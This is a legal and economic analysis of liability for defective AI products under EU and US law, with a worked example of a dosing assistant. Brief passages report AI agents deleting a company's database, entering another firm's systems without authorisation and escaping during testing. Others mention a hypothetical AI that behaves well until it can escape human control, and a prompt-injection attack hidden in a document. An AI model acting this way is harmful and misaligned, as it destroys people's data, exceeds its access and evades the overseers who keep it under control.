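Many AI failures that have not been discovered in a particular model could be. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026, a developer could hardly argue that nobody knew coding agents might run destructive commands. The same has been true of unauthorised access since OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems in July. American law already covers some of these risks. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York require the most advanced developers to adopt safety protocols against AI systems that commit serious crimes on their own. California's list of crimes includes cyberattacks, extortion and theft.

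A developer can know that a kind of failure exists without being able to find it in a given model. A flaw that makes an agent destroy data once in 100,000 tasks can be found, but finding it is expensive. The European Court of Justice made no explicit allowance for cost, although a national court might consider it when deciding what knowledge was accessible.

The defence is more likely to succeed if no existing test can provoke the failure. Weil's example of an AI system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control could be such a case. Researchers have warned about this possibility for years, so a court would have to decide whether a general warning makes a defect discoverable. If it does, the defence will almost never succeed for AI, since somebody has predicted most kinds of failure. If a defect is discoverable only when there is a working method for finding it, the defence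 could cover some of the most dangerous failures. The second reading seems to fit Article 11 better, because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, rather than whether anyone had imagined it.

American negligence law could be harsher in such cases. Weil argues that negligence can't reach harm from behaviour that science can't predict or prevent, because the developer had no reasonable precaution to take. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent, much as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's dangerous behaviour unpredictable. Developers instead claimed that they had taken reasonable precautions.

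If Ramakrishnan is right, an American developer might have to pay for a flaw that European law would excuse, even though European product liability is supposedly strict.

### A flaw only the developer could find

An integrator can be liable for a defective model inside its product. Whether it can use the development-risk defence probably depends on why it couldn't find the flaw.

A published method might reveal the flaw, but only to somebody with access to the model's internal workings, which the developer keeps private. The objective test depends on the state of knowledge, not on whether a particular firm could apply it. The integrator therefore probably can't use the defence, even though it had no way to apply the method.

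The integrator has a better argument if the developer found the flaw with an unpublished method and told nobody. The developer can't credibly claim that the flaw was undiscoverable, but the integrator had no access to the finding.

An integrator that must pay for flaws it can't test for has good reason to demand the developer's test results, or an indemnity, before it buys. But if a private finding could deprive it of the defence, it may prefer not to see the developer's unpublished research.

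The developer may want to share the finding for the same reason. Once the integrator knows about the flaw, both firms may be liable, and the developer may be able to recover part of the damages from the integrator. The integrator can also restrict or withdraw its product, which could prevent the harm.

An operator usually doesn't count as a manufacturer, so the defence matters less to it. It is mainly subject to national negligence law. A court is unlikely to find it careless for missing a flaw that only the developer could have found, but more likely to do so if it ignored a warning from the developer.

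### How lawsuits can discourage testing

Ramakrishnan argues that liability makes AI developers less willing to investigate risks and disclose what they find. Companies already have commercial reasons to avoid bad news about their products. The risk of lawsuits gives them another, because a company's own research can help a victim prove what caused the harm. It can also show that the company knew about the danger, which in America may lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances have long had the same incentives, but regulators often require makers of other dangerous products to test them. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable system for AI, and he worries that most of the relevant expertise is inside the companies.

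He regards strict liability as only a partial solution. The victim no longer has to prove carelessness, but evidence of carelessness can still lead to punitive damages or a larger jury award. Evidence about the cause of the harm becomes even more damaging, because the victim has fewer other things to prove. For example, a cyberattack is often harder to trace to a model that anyone can download than to one whose developer logs its use. The developer may gain from choosing the riskier release under strict liability, whereas under negligence it must weigh that gain against the chance that a court will find the release careless.

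However, testing can also help a developer in court, and skipping an expected test is a legal risk. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him and that the company had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health.

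Ramakrishnan's argument seems strongest for research into poorly understood dangers, where nobody yet expects a particular test. The argument rests on incentives and experience with other products, not on a measured fall in AI testing. Part of it applies less in Europe, because the new directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. But European developers have an extra reason not to look for dangers, because they can lose the development-risk defence as a result of what they find.

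Requiring companies to publish what they learn about their products' risks could lead them to do less research. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, compare a duty to disclose with a rule that lets firms stay silent. For any given amount of research, mandatory disclosure is better because it informs customers. But firms do more research if they can keep unfavourable results to themselves, so either rule may be better overall, both when firms have no liability and when they are liable for negligence.

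Under strict liability, firms in the model don't mind revealing risks, and the two rules have the same effect. The development-risk defence probably brings back some of the problem, because a firm no longer pays for every risk it leaves undiscovered.

### Giving firms a reason to look

Protected reporting, one possible reply to Ramakrishnan, would let developers tell a regulator about risks without victims being able to use the reports in court. Suppose finding the flaw in the example requires a new method, and a developer that reports the flaw keeps its defence. Research then costs the developer 1 instead of 4.5. But doing nothing still costs 0, and a developer that finds the flaw has no liability-based reason to spend 4 on reducing the danger. Protected reporting must therefore be accompanied by a separate duty to test for flaws and act on the results.

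Ramakrishnan suggests several penalties that legislatures could consider. A developer that harmed somebody could owe extra damages if it hadn't tried to discover and disclose the harm, or hadn't employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to employ such investigators. Legislatures could also penalize a developer for leaving out a precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

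Such penalties may need to be large. In the example, a developer that does no research has a 5% chance of causing harm. If it could otherwise use the defence, only a penalty above 90, almost as much as the harm itself, would persuade it to do the research. Ramakrishnan's penalties would also apply only after a victim had won a lawsuit. In Europe, a developer with a successful development-risk defence would never pay them, so the law would have to penalise developers directly for skipping research.

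A court could also draw an adverse inference, presuming that a missing test would have found the flaw unless the developer proves otherwise. Under a related rule in the European Union's directive, courts must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it holds. That rule discourages firms from hiding test results, but it does not address tests they never ran.

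An adverse inference would give developers a strong reason to run those tests, possibly too strong. For example, the research that finds 60% of flaws is worth 0.9, but doing it would save a developer 2.9. A developer that skipped the research would pay for every flaw, at an expected cost of 5, while one that did it would pay 2.1 and could use the defence for the flaws it missed. Developers might therefore spend far more on testing than it was worth. Courts could limit the waste by drawing the inference only when a developer had skipped tests that experts recommended before the accident.

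Fondazione Rosselli proposed a similar compromise, in which producers would keep the defence unless they had been negligent in assessing unknown risks and acting to reduce them. This would reward developers for looking for such risks, but a court would again have to judge how much research was enough.

A regulator could require the research before release instead of waiting for an accident. In the example, a developer that had to do the research would lose its defence if it found the flaw, so it would then take the safety measure. The total cost would fall from 5 to 4.5 without any extra penalty for the harm. But the regulator would have to check that the developer had really looked for flaws, because a developer that expected to pay for whatever it found would have reason to choose a test that was easy to pass.

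## European product liability rules for software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries that their defective products cause. It gives them few ways to avoid liability apart from the development-risk defence. The rules cover products that reach the European market after 8 December 2026.

Suppose a European start-up sells hospitals an assistant that suggests drug doses, using an American developer's model that it accesses over the internet. The assistant suggests ten times the right dose, a nurse gives it, and the patient suffers lasting kidney damage. The start-up is an integrator, the hospital is an operator, and the patient is a third party. About a dozen articles of the directive determine how much each firm has to gain from preventing such an accident.

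### Software as a product

Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product, as Januschewsky notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles this by listing software among the products covered. Under the directive's recitals, which are explanatory notes that help courts interpret it, software counts whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so the developer can't avoid liability by keeping the model on its own servers.

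The recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. The start-up might argue that a wrong dose is only wrong information. This argument seems weak for a tool that works out doses, because under the recitals software can also cause damage through its execution, and the assistant produced this answer for this patient. The argument is stronger for a general chatbot that repeats a false claim from a website.

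### Who counts as a manufacturer

The start-up is a manufacturer because it developed the assistant and sells it under its own name, though either reason would be enough. As ActuIA points out, a firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable even if it was not at fault, so an integrator can't avoid liability by leaving nearly all the work to its suppliers.

The developer makes a component, which Article 4 defines as any item, "tangible or intangible", integrated into or connected to a product. The recitals mention providers of AI systems rather than of models, but a model easily fits this definition.

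Article 8 makes the start-up liable for a defect anywhere in the assistant, including one in the developer's model. The developer is liable only if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. If the model misread a decimal comma, for example, both firms are liable for the overdose. If the start-up's own software sent the patient's weight in pounds when the model expected kilograms, only the start-up is liable. Article 11 also exempts a component maker from liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the integrator's instructions.

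The start-up therefore has reason to test everything it sells, including a model it didn't train. The developer has reason to make the model safer, but also to publish detailed instructions for integrators, because these would help it prove that somebody else's design was at fault.

Many integrators in Europe use American or Chinese models. If a manufacturer is outside the European Union, the victim can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Even so, many victims would probably find it easiest to sue the local integrator and leave it to recover what it can from the developer abroad.

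Shops, other distributors and some online marketplaces are liable only if they fail to name a responsible firm in the Union, or their own supplier, within a month of the victim's request. They therefore have a reason to keep good records but very little reason to test what they sell.

The hospital is not a manufacturer if it only uses the assistant, but it would be one if it had built the assistant itself, because Article 4 includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The directive also covers products that a company puts into service, which includes the first commercial use of a product that was never on the market. Januschewsky, who builds software tools with an AI coding assistant, treats tools for purely personal use as outside the rules because they never reach the market, but this seems too optimistic for a business. As AI makes it cheaper for hospitals and banks to write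 their own software, more operators could become manufacturers without realizing it.

### What counts as a defect

Under European product liability rules, a manufacturer is liable only for harm caused by a defect in its product. Article 7 treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The recitals set a higher standard for products such as life-sustaining medical devices.

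It's unclear how courts will apply this to an assistant that is usually right. In the worked example, a 5% chance of harm remains after both firms take care. If courts treat any tenfold overdose as a defect, the firms pay for this remaining harm, as under strict liability. If courts instead ask whether the assistant was as safe as such tools can reasonably be, two careful firms owe nothing, and the rule works more like negligence. The recitals give some support to the first approach, since they state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

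A warning that the assistant can make mistakes won't make a defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, and the recitals give the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. An integrator therefore can't safely assume that a tired nurse will check every answer. It would do better to build in a block on impossible doses, which is cheap and doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

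Under another recital, a court may find a product defective without examining it if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could matter a great deal to developers of hosted models, because all their customers may be using the same version. If a court found that version defective in one case, people harmed by other products built on it might have much less to prove.

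### Updates and learning

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they released the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. Courts must also take into account a product's ability to keep learning after release.

The directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a firm that could have fixed a dangerous flaw may be liable for leaving it in place. This liability doesn't apply if the product's owner fails to install a fix. The developer therefore has a reason to publish fixes quickly, and perhaps to replace old versions without waiting for customers to agree.

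If the developer automatically replaces one version with another that is better on average but worse at paediatric doses, the start-up remains liable for the assistant because it agreed to let the developer supply updates. It therefore has to retest after each update or pay for a version that doesn't change.

Under Article 7, a product isn't defective merely because a better product or version has come out, which limits the pressure to improve. A developer can keep selling an older model after releasing a safer one, as long as the older model still meets the public's legitimate expectations.

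### Proving the claim

Rules of evidence can affect safety spending as much as the rules on who is liable. In the worked example, if the other firm is already careful, the developer takes care only if it expects to pay for at least 80% of the harm, and the deployer only if it expects to pay for at least 40%. Even a firm that had to pay all the damages would therefore skip its safety measure if victims won less than 80% of their cases (for the developer) or 40% (for the deployer).

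Under Article 10, the patient must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Article 9 makes this easier by requiring a defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible. Disclosure must be proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. According to the recitals, the evidence to be disclosed includes documents that the defendant must create by compiling or sorting evidence it already has.

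A court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A tenfold overdose might qualify, but a subtly wrong diagnosis probably wouldn't. If the product is defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of damage, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

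In complicated cases, Article 10 also requires the court to presume a defect or a causal link if the patient still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after disclosure and shows that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of such difficulties, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

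These rules give both firms a reason to keep test results and logs that could show the product worked properly. The recitals also extend the presumption of a defect to products that lack a legally required logging function. The firms may have to keep records for a long time, because a victim can usually sue until 10 years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

The second presumption depends on the safety rules that apply to the product. In 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act, its main law on the safety of AI systems, aiming to narrow the term "safety component", which helps determine which AI systems count as high-risk. If fewer systems have to meet the high-risk requirements, fewer victims can rely on a breach of them to invoke the presumption. Medical software also has its own safety rules, so the patient in this case may lose little.

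Countries are writing the evidence rules differently. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden proposed less demanding wording for "excessive difficulties", which could help victims there, though the directive may not allow it. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order companies to produce newly compiled documents, while Finland's draft excludes fines for companies that refuse to disclose.

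### Dividing the bill

If both firms are liable, Article 12 makes their liability joint and several. The patient can then claim full compensation from the developer if the start-up can't pay, provided the developer's model was defective. The directive doesn't require either firm to carry insurance. If no solvent firm is liable, Article 8 lets countries compensate victims through special schemes, but it doesn't oblige them to.

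The hospital's mistakes don't reduce what the two firms owe the patient. Under Article 13, a manufacturer remains fully liable even if somebody else's act or omission helped cause the damage. This applies if a nurse fails to check the dose. It also applies if an attacker hides instructions in a document the assistant reads, as long as the weakness the attacker exploited made the product defective. Only the fault of the injured person, or of somebody for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the damages.

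Article 13 gives the developer and the start-up a stronger reason to guard against careless users and attackers. The hospital's incentive depends on national negligence law, including whether it lets the manufacturers recover part of the damages from the hospital.

Article 14 gives a firm that has paid the patient recourse against the other liable firms, but leaves the details to national law. The start-up may find this claim harder to win than the patient's. The directive's disclosure rules and presumptions help people who claim compensation for their damage, and it isn't clear that they also help a firm seeking its money back. In some countries, a firm that pays takes over the victim's rights, and Article 5 allows a person who has done so to bring the victim's claim, so the start-up might get the same help there. Elsewhere, the start-up could lose to the patient because the court presumed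 a defect, then fail to prove the same defect against the developer. The integrator would then bear more of the cost than one would expect from the directive's text.

A manufacturer that integrates a small firm's software into its product can agree by contract not to seek recourse against that firm. A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting the companies linked to it. According to the recitals, this exception is meant to support innovation. The largest model developers are too big to qualify, but a small company that supplies a specialised medical model could. A waiver would give that company less reason to take care, although a victim could still sue it directly.

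Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's and Slovakia's drafts left this exception out. Germany said ordinary contract law already made it unnecessary. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026) notes that Hungary adopted the exception but uses its own definition of a small firm.

Article 15 prevents any contract or national law from limiting what the victim can claim. The recitals rule out financial ceilings on a firm's liability. The two firms can still use caps and indemnities to decide between themselves who finally pays, as far as national law permits.

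### Changing the facts

The next table shows how the two firms' liability changes with the facts.

| Version of the case | Is the start-up liable to the patient? | Is the developer liable to the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself has the flaw | Yes | Yes |
| The start-up's own software has the flaw | Yes | No |
| The start-up caused the flaw by fine-tuning the model through the developer's service | Yes | Unclear |
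| The start-up caused the flaw by fine-tuning a downloaded model | Yes | Probably not |
| A university gave the model away, and the model has the flaw | Yes | No |
| The patient lost only money | No | No |

Fine-tuning the model, or training it further on new data, hardly changes the start-up's position, because the start-up is already the manufacturer of the assistant. The developer's position depends mainly on whether it kept control of the model. Under Article 4, a modification is within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises or consents to it.

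A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service has presumably consented to its customers' changes to the model, so it can't argue that the defect arose only after release. It could still argue that the customer's training data amounted to instructions, which would bring back the component maker's defence. Until courts decide, the developer has good reason to test whether fine-tuned versions of its model have lost safeguards.

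If the start-up downloads the model and trains it on its own servers, the developer has a better case that it isn't responsible. But the licence for such a model often permits modification. If that permission counts as consent, a developer could remain responsible for thousands of altered versions it has never seen. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the integration of another component merely by making it technically possible or by not prohibiting it. A court could apply the same reasoning to modifications, although expressly permitting them goes further than not prohibiting them.

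### When modification makes the deployer a manufacturer

Modification matters more for the hospital. Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law determines what is substantial if it has a threshold. If it has none, a modification is substantial when it meets both of these conditions:

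- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new one or increases the risk.

If the hospital trains the assistant to recognise local drug names, the change probably isn't substantial, because the purpose and the risk stay much the same. If the hospital trains an assistant designed for adult patients to suggest doses for newborns, both conditions are probably met, and the hospital becomes a manufacturer unless the start-up consented.

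The hospital would then have a manufacturer's usual defences, and could also escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product its changes didn't affect. This extra defence makes sense for a refurbished machine with a new motor and an old brake, but it works badly for a neural network, because fine-tuning can alter behaviour on subjects unrelated to the new data.

The rule gives operators a good reason to leave safeguards alone and to ask before they retrain a product. But it may also let manufacturers pass on more liability by foreseeing less, because an operator doesn't become a manufacturer by making a modification that the original manufacturer foresaw in its risk assessment. A court could limit this by holding the original manufacturer responsible for any reasonably foreseeable use, even if its risk assessment omitted that use.

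The AI Act has its own test and terms. Under the Act, the developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, the start-up is the provider of an AI system, and the hospital is a deployer. Model providers must give integrators documentation of the model's capabilities and limits, which should help them with the problem of hidden safety work.

A firm that modifies another company's general-purpose model can become a model provider itself. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold for when this happens: the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a start-up modifying it would become a provider only by using more than 10²⁵ operations, which few start-ups could afford.

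| | Product Liability Directive | AI Act guidelines on models |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Unforeseen change and added risk | Computing power used |
| Cheap fine-tuning that removes safeguards | Can be enough | Far below the threshold |
| Result of passing the test | Liability to injured people | Regulatory duties for the modification |

Modifying a model with a small amount of training can make a firm liable as a manufacturer without giving it any of a model provider's duties under the AI Act. Holding the firm liable seems reasonable as a way to compensate victims, since a little training can do a lot of damage. But the firm most likely to pay for the damage from a dangerous change may have no duty to evaluate the changed model in the way its original developer had to.

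Under the AI Act's separate rule for high-risk systems, a firm takes over the provider's duties if it puts its name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This rule is closer to the directive's approach and is more likely to affect the hospital with the newborns.

### Free and open models

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university gives away an open-source model and a start-up builds an assistant on it, the start-up, not the university, is liable for the model's defects. The start-up also can't use the directive to recover the cost from the university.

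In the worked example, the start-up would take its own measure, but it couldn't expect liability to make the university take the developer's. Unlike a customer of a closed model, the start-up can do the missing alignment work itself. Whether it should depends on the cost. The developer's measure costs 4 per deployment when many customers share it, but a single start-up might have to pay far more.

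Software that a business supplies free of charge may not qualify for the open-source exception, because it can still be part of a commercial activity. Under the recitals, software is also commercial if its supplier charges for it, or asks for personal data and uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A company that publishes a model in order to sell hosting or support for it would have difficulty relying on the exception. A developer whose licence restricts how people use the model might also have difficulty, because the recitals describe open-source licences as allowing anyone to run, change and redistribute the software.

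Januschewsky suspects that even a free tool on a company's website falls outside the exception, because the business context matters more than the price. That seems right as a general approach, but it will be difficult to apply to research groups funded by large companies.

### Losses that nobody can claim

If the assistant wrongly tells the patient to pay €5,000 for a private scan and the patient loses only money, the patient has no claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and loss of data. The recitals exclude purely financial losses, privacy breaches and discrimination, though national law may provide another claim.

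Only natural persons can claim, so a nurse injured at work is covered but a company isn't. The directive also excludes property that a person uses only for professional purposes. The exclusion for data is wider and includes any data used professionally, even if the owner also uses it privately. If a self-employed photographer keeps family pictures and client work on one laptop, damage to the laptop is covered, but probably not the loss of files used for both purposes.

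The PocketOS accident would fall almost entirely outside these rules. PocketOS and the rental companies are businesses, the database was used for professional purposes, and drivers who couldn't collect their cars lost time and money rather than property. If a similar accident happened in Europe next year, neither the developer nor the integrator would owe anything under the directive.

These gaps affect how much firms spend on safety and which measures they choose. If half the expected harm from an AI product falls outside the directive and no other law makes the firms pay for it, the developer's measure in the worked example saves at most 2.5 in damages and isn't worth its price of 4. Firms will also prefer measures that prevent injuries to measures that prevent unfair hiring decisions or drained bank accounts, even if the second kind would do more good per euro. However, small claims now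 matter more because, as Januschewsky notes, the new rules abolish the €500 that victims previously had to bear themselves for damage to property.

The directive also has a gap for harm during testing. A company isn't liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose experimental agent escapes from a test could argue that testing isn't yet use. If the test took place in California, the developer could add that the first use wasn't in the European Union. However, Article 4 counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, so a developer that already relies on an unreleased model for its daily work in Europe would have a weaker argument. In any case, most of the organisations that such agents have broken into are companies, which can't claim compensation under the directive.

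### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for victims who sue under national rules on fault. It would have made their claims easier to prove, including claims by companies and claims for any kind of damage that national law compensated, but it wouldn't have made anyone liable without fault.

The proposal would have let courts order the providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care. The court could also have presumed that such a breach influenced the system's output, if the victim proved the defendant's fault and the influence was reasonably likely. For systems that weren't high-risk, this second presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link was excessively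 difficult to prove. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

The proposal would probably have done little for the injured patient, because its recitals left out cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided what to do, as the nurse did. It would have mattered more if the assistant had controlled the infusion pump directly and the hospital had ignored the instructions for supervising it. A rejected job applicant could also have used the proposal against an employer whose software discriminated.

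The proposed AI Liability Directive would probably have affected safety spending mainly among operators. The Product Liability Directive places liability mostly on the developer and the integrator, and leaves the liability of ordinary operators, such as hospitals and employers, to national law. Under the AI Liability Directive, an operator that failed to monitor a high-risk system would have been more likely to lose in court, so it would have had more reason to spend on monitoring.

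The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify European law and make the economy more competitive, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). In its work programme for that year, the Commission gave the more practical reason that it foresaw no agreement on the text.

### The debate on reviving it

In 2026, AI agents that escaped during testing revived the argument over the Commission's withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. On 22 October, the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, disagreed openly in the European Parliament. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that the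 manufacturer has to pay for the damage. She wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right group, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has also argued that the Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents.

The disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that several members of Parliament see gaps in the law. He named van Sparrentak and the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, but also Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who has criticised the Commission for enforcing the AI Act too weakly.

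Kokalari's side has a reasonable point about prevention. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. It can act before anyone gets hurt, which a court can't do in a claim for damages. But the fines don't compensate victims, and parts of the AI Act are not yet in force. The effect of the fines on a developer's spending also depends on how likely the Commission is to detect a breach, which is the part of enforcement Voss doubts.

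Bringing back the 2022 text wouldn't fully satisfy the other side either. Its presumptions mainly helped victims who couldn't connect a company's fault to an AI system's behaviour. That connection is easier to show when OpenAI has already disclosed that its agents entered another company's systems. The victim may find it harder to show that the developer was careless, or that national law compensates a purely financial loss. A law that did what van Sparrentak asks would need to make developers liable for harm from their experiments, and probably let companies claim too.

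The idea has some support outside Parliament. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### When and where the rules apply

The new directive originally covered products released after 9 December 2026, and the old directive continued to cover those released before that date, so neither covered products released on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 extended the new directive to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December.

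Older products stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A small bug fix to an old program won't have this effect. The directive's recitals apply the rule to changes that an AI system makes to itself through continuous learning. Since developers replace and update their models so often, most AI products on sale will probably come under the new rules within a year or two.

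Few countries seem ready to meet the 9 December deadline for writing the directive into national law.

| Country | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted its law in December 2025, the first to do so |
| Lithuania | Adopted its law on 25 June 2026 |
| Croatia | Adopted its law on 7 July 2026 |
| Germany | Passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October 2026 |
| Sweden | Government proposed a law on 15 October 2026 |
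| Austria | Consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November 2026 |

The dates for Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia come from Reed Smith, and those for Germany and Austria from Januschewsky, who found no government bill in the Austrian parliament on 4 December. Sweden's date comes from Regeringskansliet's *Stärkt skydd för den som drabbas av skador från bristfälliga produkter* (2026). In late summer, Reed Smith counted 12 countries with drafts, including Germany and Sweden, and seven that had taken only first steps, including France and Ireland. It knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Some of these countries may have made progress since.

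In a country that misses the deadline, a patient can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Its courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but that may not be enough if that law is unclear about software. A developer that sells one model across Europe will probably prepare for the new rules anyway. A small integrator that sells only in Austria has less reason to hurry, although Januschewsky advises Austrian firms to act as if the new law already applied.

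The new rules don't cover products released before 9 December 2026, so no court has yet decided a case under them and there is no evidence of how they affect spending on safety. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that it will become clear only with the first judgments how the rules work in practice in Germany, particularly which software errors justify compensation.

The directive requires EU countries to publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission to collect them in a public database that researchers can use. The database will miss private settlements and cases that end in the lower courts, so it may not accurately show what firms pay. The Commission must also evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030, including its costs and benefits and the availability of insurance. The directive doesn't specifically require the Commission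 to find out whether developers and deployers tested their products more, which will be difficult to establish without figures from before December 2026.

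## When suppliers withdraw

A developer that faces more liability can take more care, but it can also raise its fee, ban the most dangerous uses of its model, or stop selling the model.

Suppose a developer earns 4 on each of 1,000 deployments (in thousands of euros, as in the worked example), before paying for safety or damages. Ten of these deployments are as dangerous as the one in the worked example, and the rest are harmless. If only the developer is liable, each dangerous deployment costs it 14 in care and expected damages. Together, the ten bring in 40 and cost 140, so the developer would be 100 better off without them and would lose only 1% of its sales.

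The developer could instead charge each dangerous customer at least 10 more. A hospital that values the deployment at 30 would probably pay. But to set the right fee, the developer has to know how dangerous each use is, whereas it can ban all medical uses without knowing much about any of them.

Some withdrawals are good for society. A dangerous deployment costs society 14, so one worth only 8 should end, but losing one worth 30 makes society 16 worse off.

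Suppliers are most likely to withdraw when they sell a general-purpose input and earn little from the dangerous use. A firm that sold only to hospitals would have to close if it stopped serving them, so it would try harder to make its product safer or charge more for it.

A rich supplier is also more likely to leave than a poor one. A judgment-proof developer with assets of 15 would expect to pay at most 3 in damages per dangerous deployment, so it could skip its safety measure and still make a profit of 1. If it replaced the rich developer, the total cost of care and harm would rise from 14 to 20.

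### The jaw implant lawsuits

The best evidence on supplier withdrawal comes from American medical implants, which Galasso and Luo study in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Their 2019 working version describes the events in detail.

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of implants that replace the jaw joint. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its implant in 1983, and oral surgeons across the country adopted it. Several years later, surgeons found that implants were breaking apart and that patients were losing bone. Patients sued, and Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990.

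Patients then sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied Vitek with a polymer. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont had earned only a few thousand dollars from all the implants. It faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million, or over $60,000 per lawsuit. At five cents an implant, DuPont would have had to supply material for more than 1.2 million implants to cover the cost of one lawsuit.

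A higher price might have been enough if DuPont had known the risk. Revenue of $5,000 would mean it supplied material for about 100,000 implants, so an extra $400 per implant would have paid for its defence. Many patients might have accepted that price for a working jaw. But a DuPont lawyer told Galasso and Luo that nobody in the industry had expected mass lawsuits against a supplier of raw materials.

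Around the same time, recipients of silicone breast implants were suing the suppliers of silicone. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993, DuPont told its customers that it would do the same within about a year. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason. They had little revenue to lose, because the implant market for polymers was worth only 0.005% of the revenue from other industries.

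Many of the remaining suppliers demanded indemnities, along with proof that the buyer had enough insurance and other assets to honour them. Galasso and Luo suggest that more suppliers didn't do this because negotiating with many small buyers cost too much compared with the profit on the sales, and because the two sides would have had to agree on a risk that neither understood.

In their model, a supplier facing growing liability first raises its price and eventually stops selling to implant makers. The most any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1, and the supplier expects to pay *l* in liability for each unit it sells. Its best price is (1 + *l*)/2, at which it sells (1 − *l*)/2 units. If *l* rises from 0 to 0.5, the price rises from 0.50 to 0.75 and sales fall by half. Once *l* reaches 1, no implant maker would pay more than the liability, so the supplier leaves the market.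 It still sells to other industries, so it has almost as much reason to develop new materials as it did before the lawsuits.

### The effect on new implants

Galasso and Luo measured the effect on innovation by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They searched the patents for words such as "prosthesis" and "implantable", and classified a technical category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants because the scandals could have reduced demand for those products directly.

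| Outcome | Estimated change after 1990 |
|---|---|
| Implant patents, compared with other device patents | −36% |
| FDA applications for high-risk implants, compared with similar devices | −50% |
| Patents for the polymers used in implants | No clear change |
| Number of implant operations, compared with other operations | No clear change |

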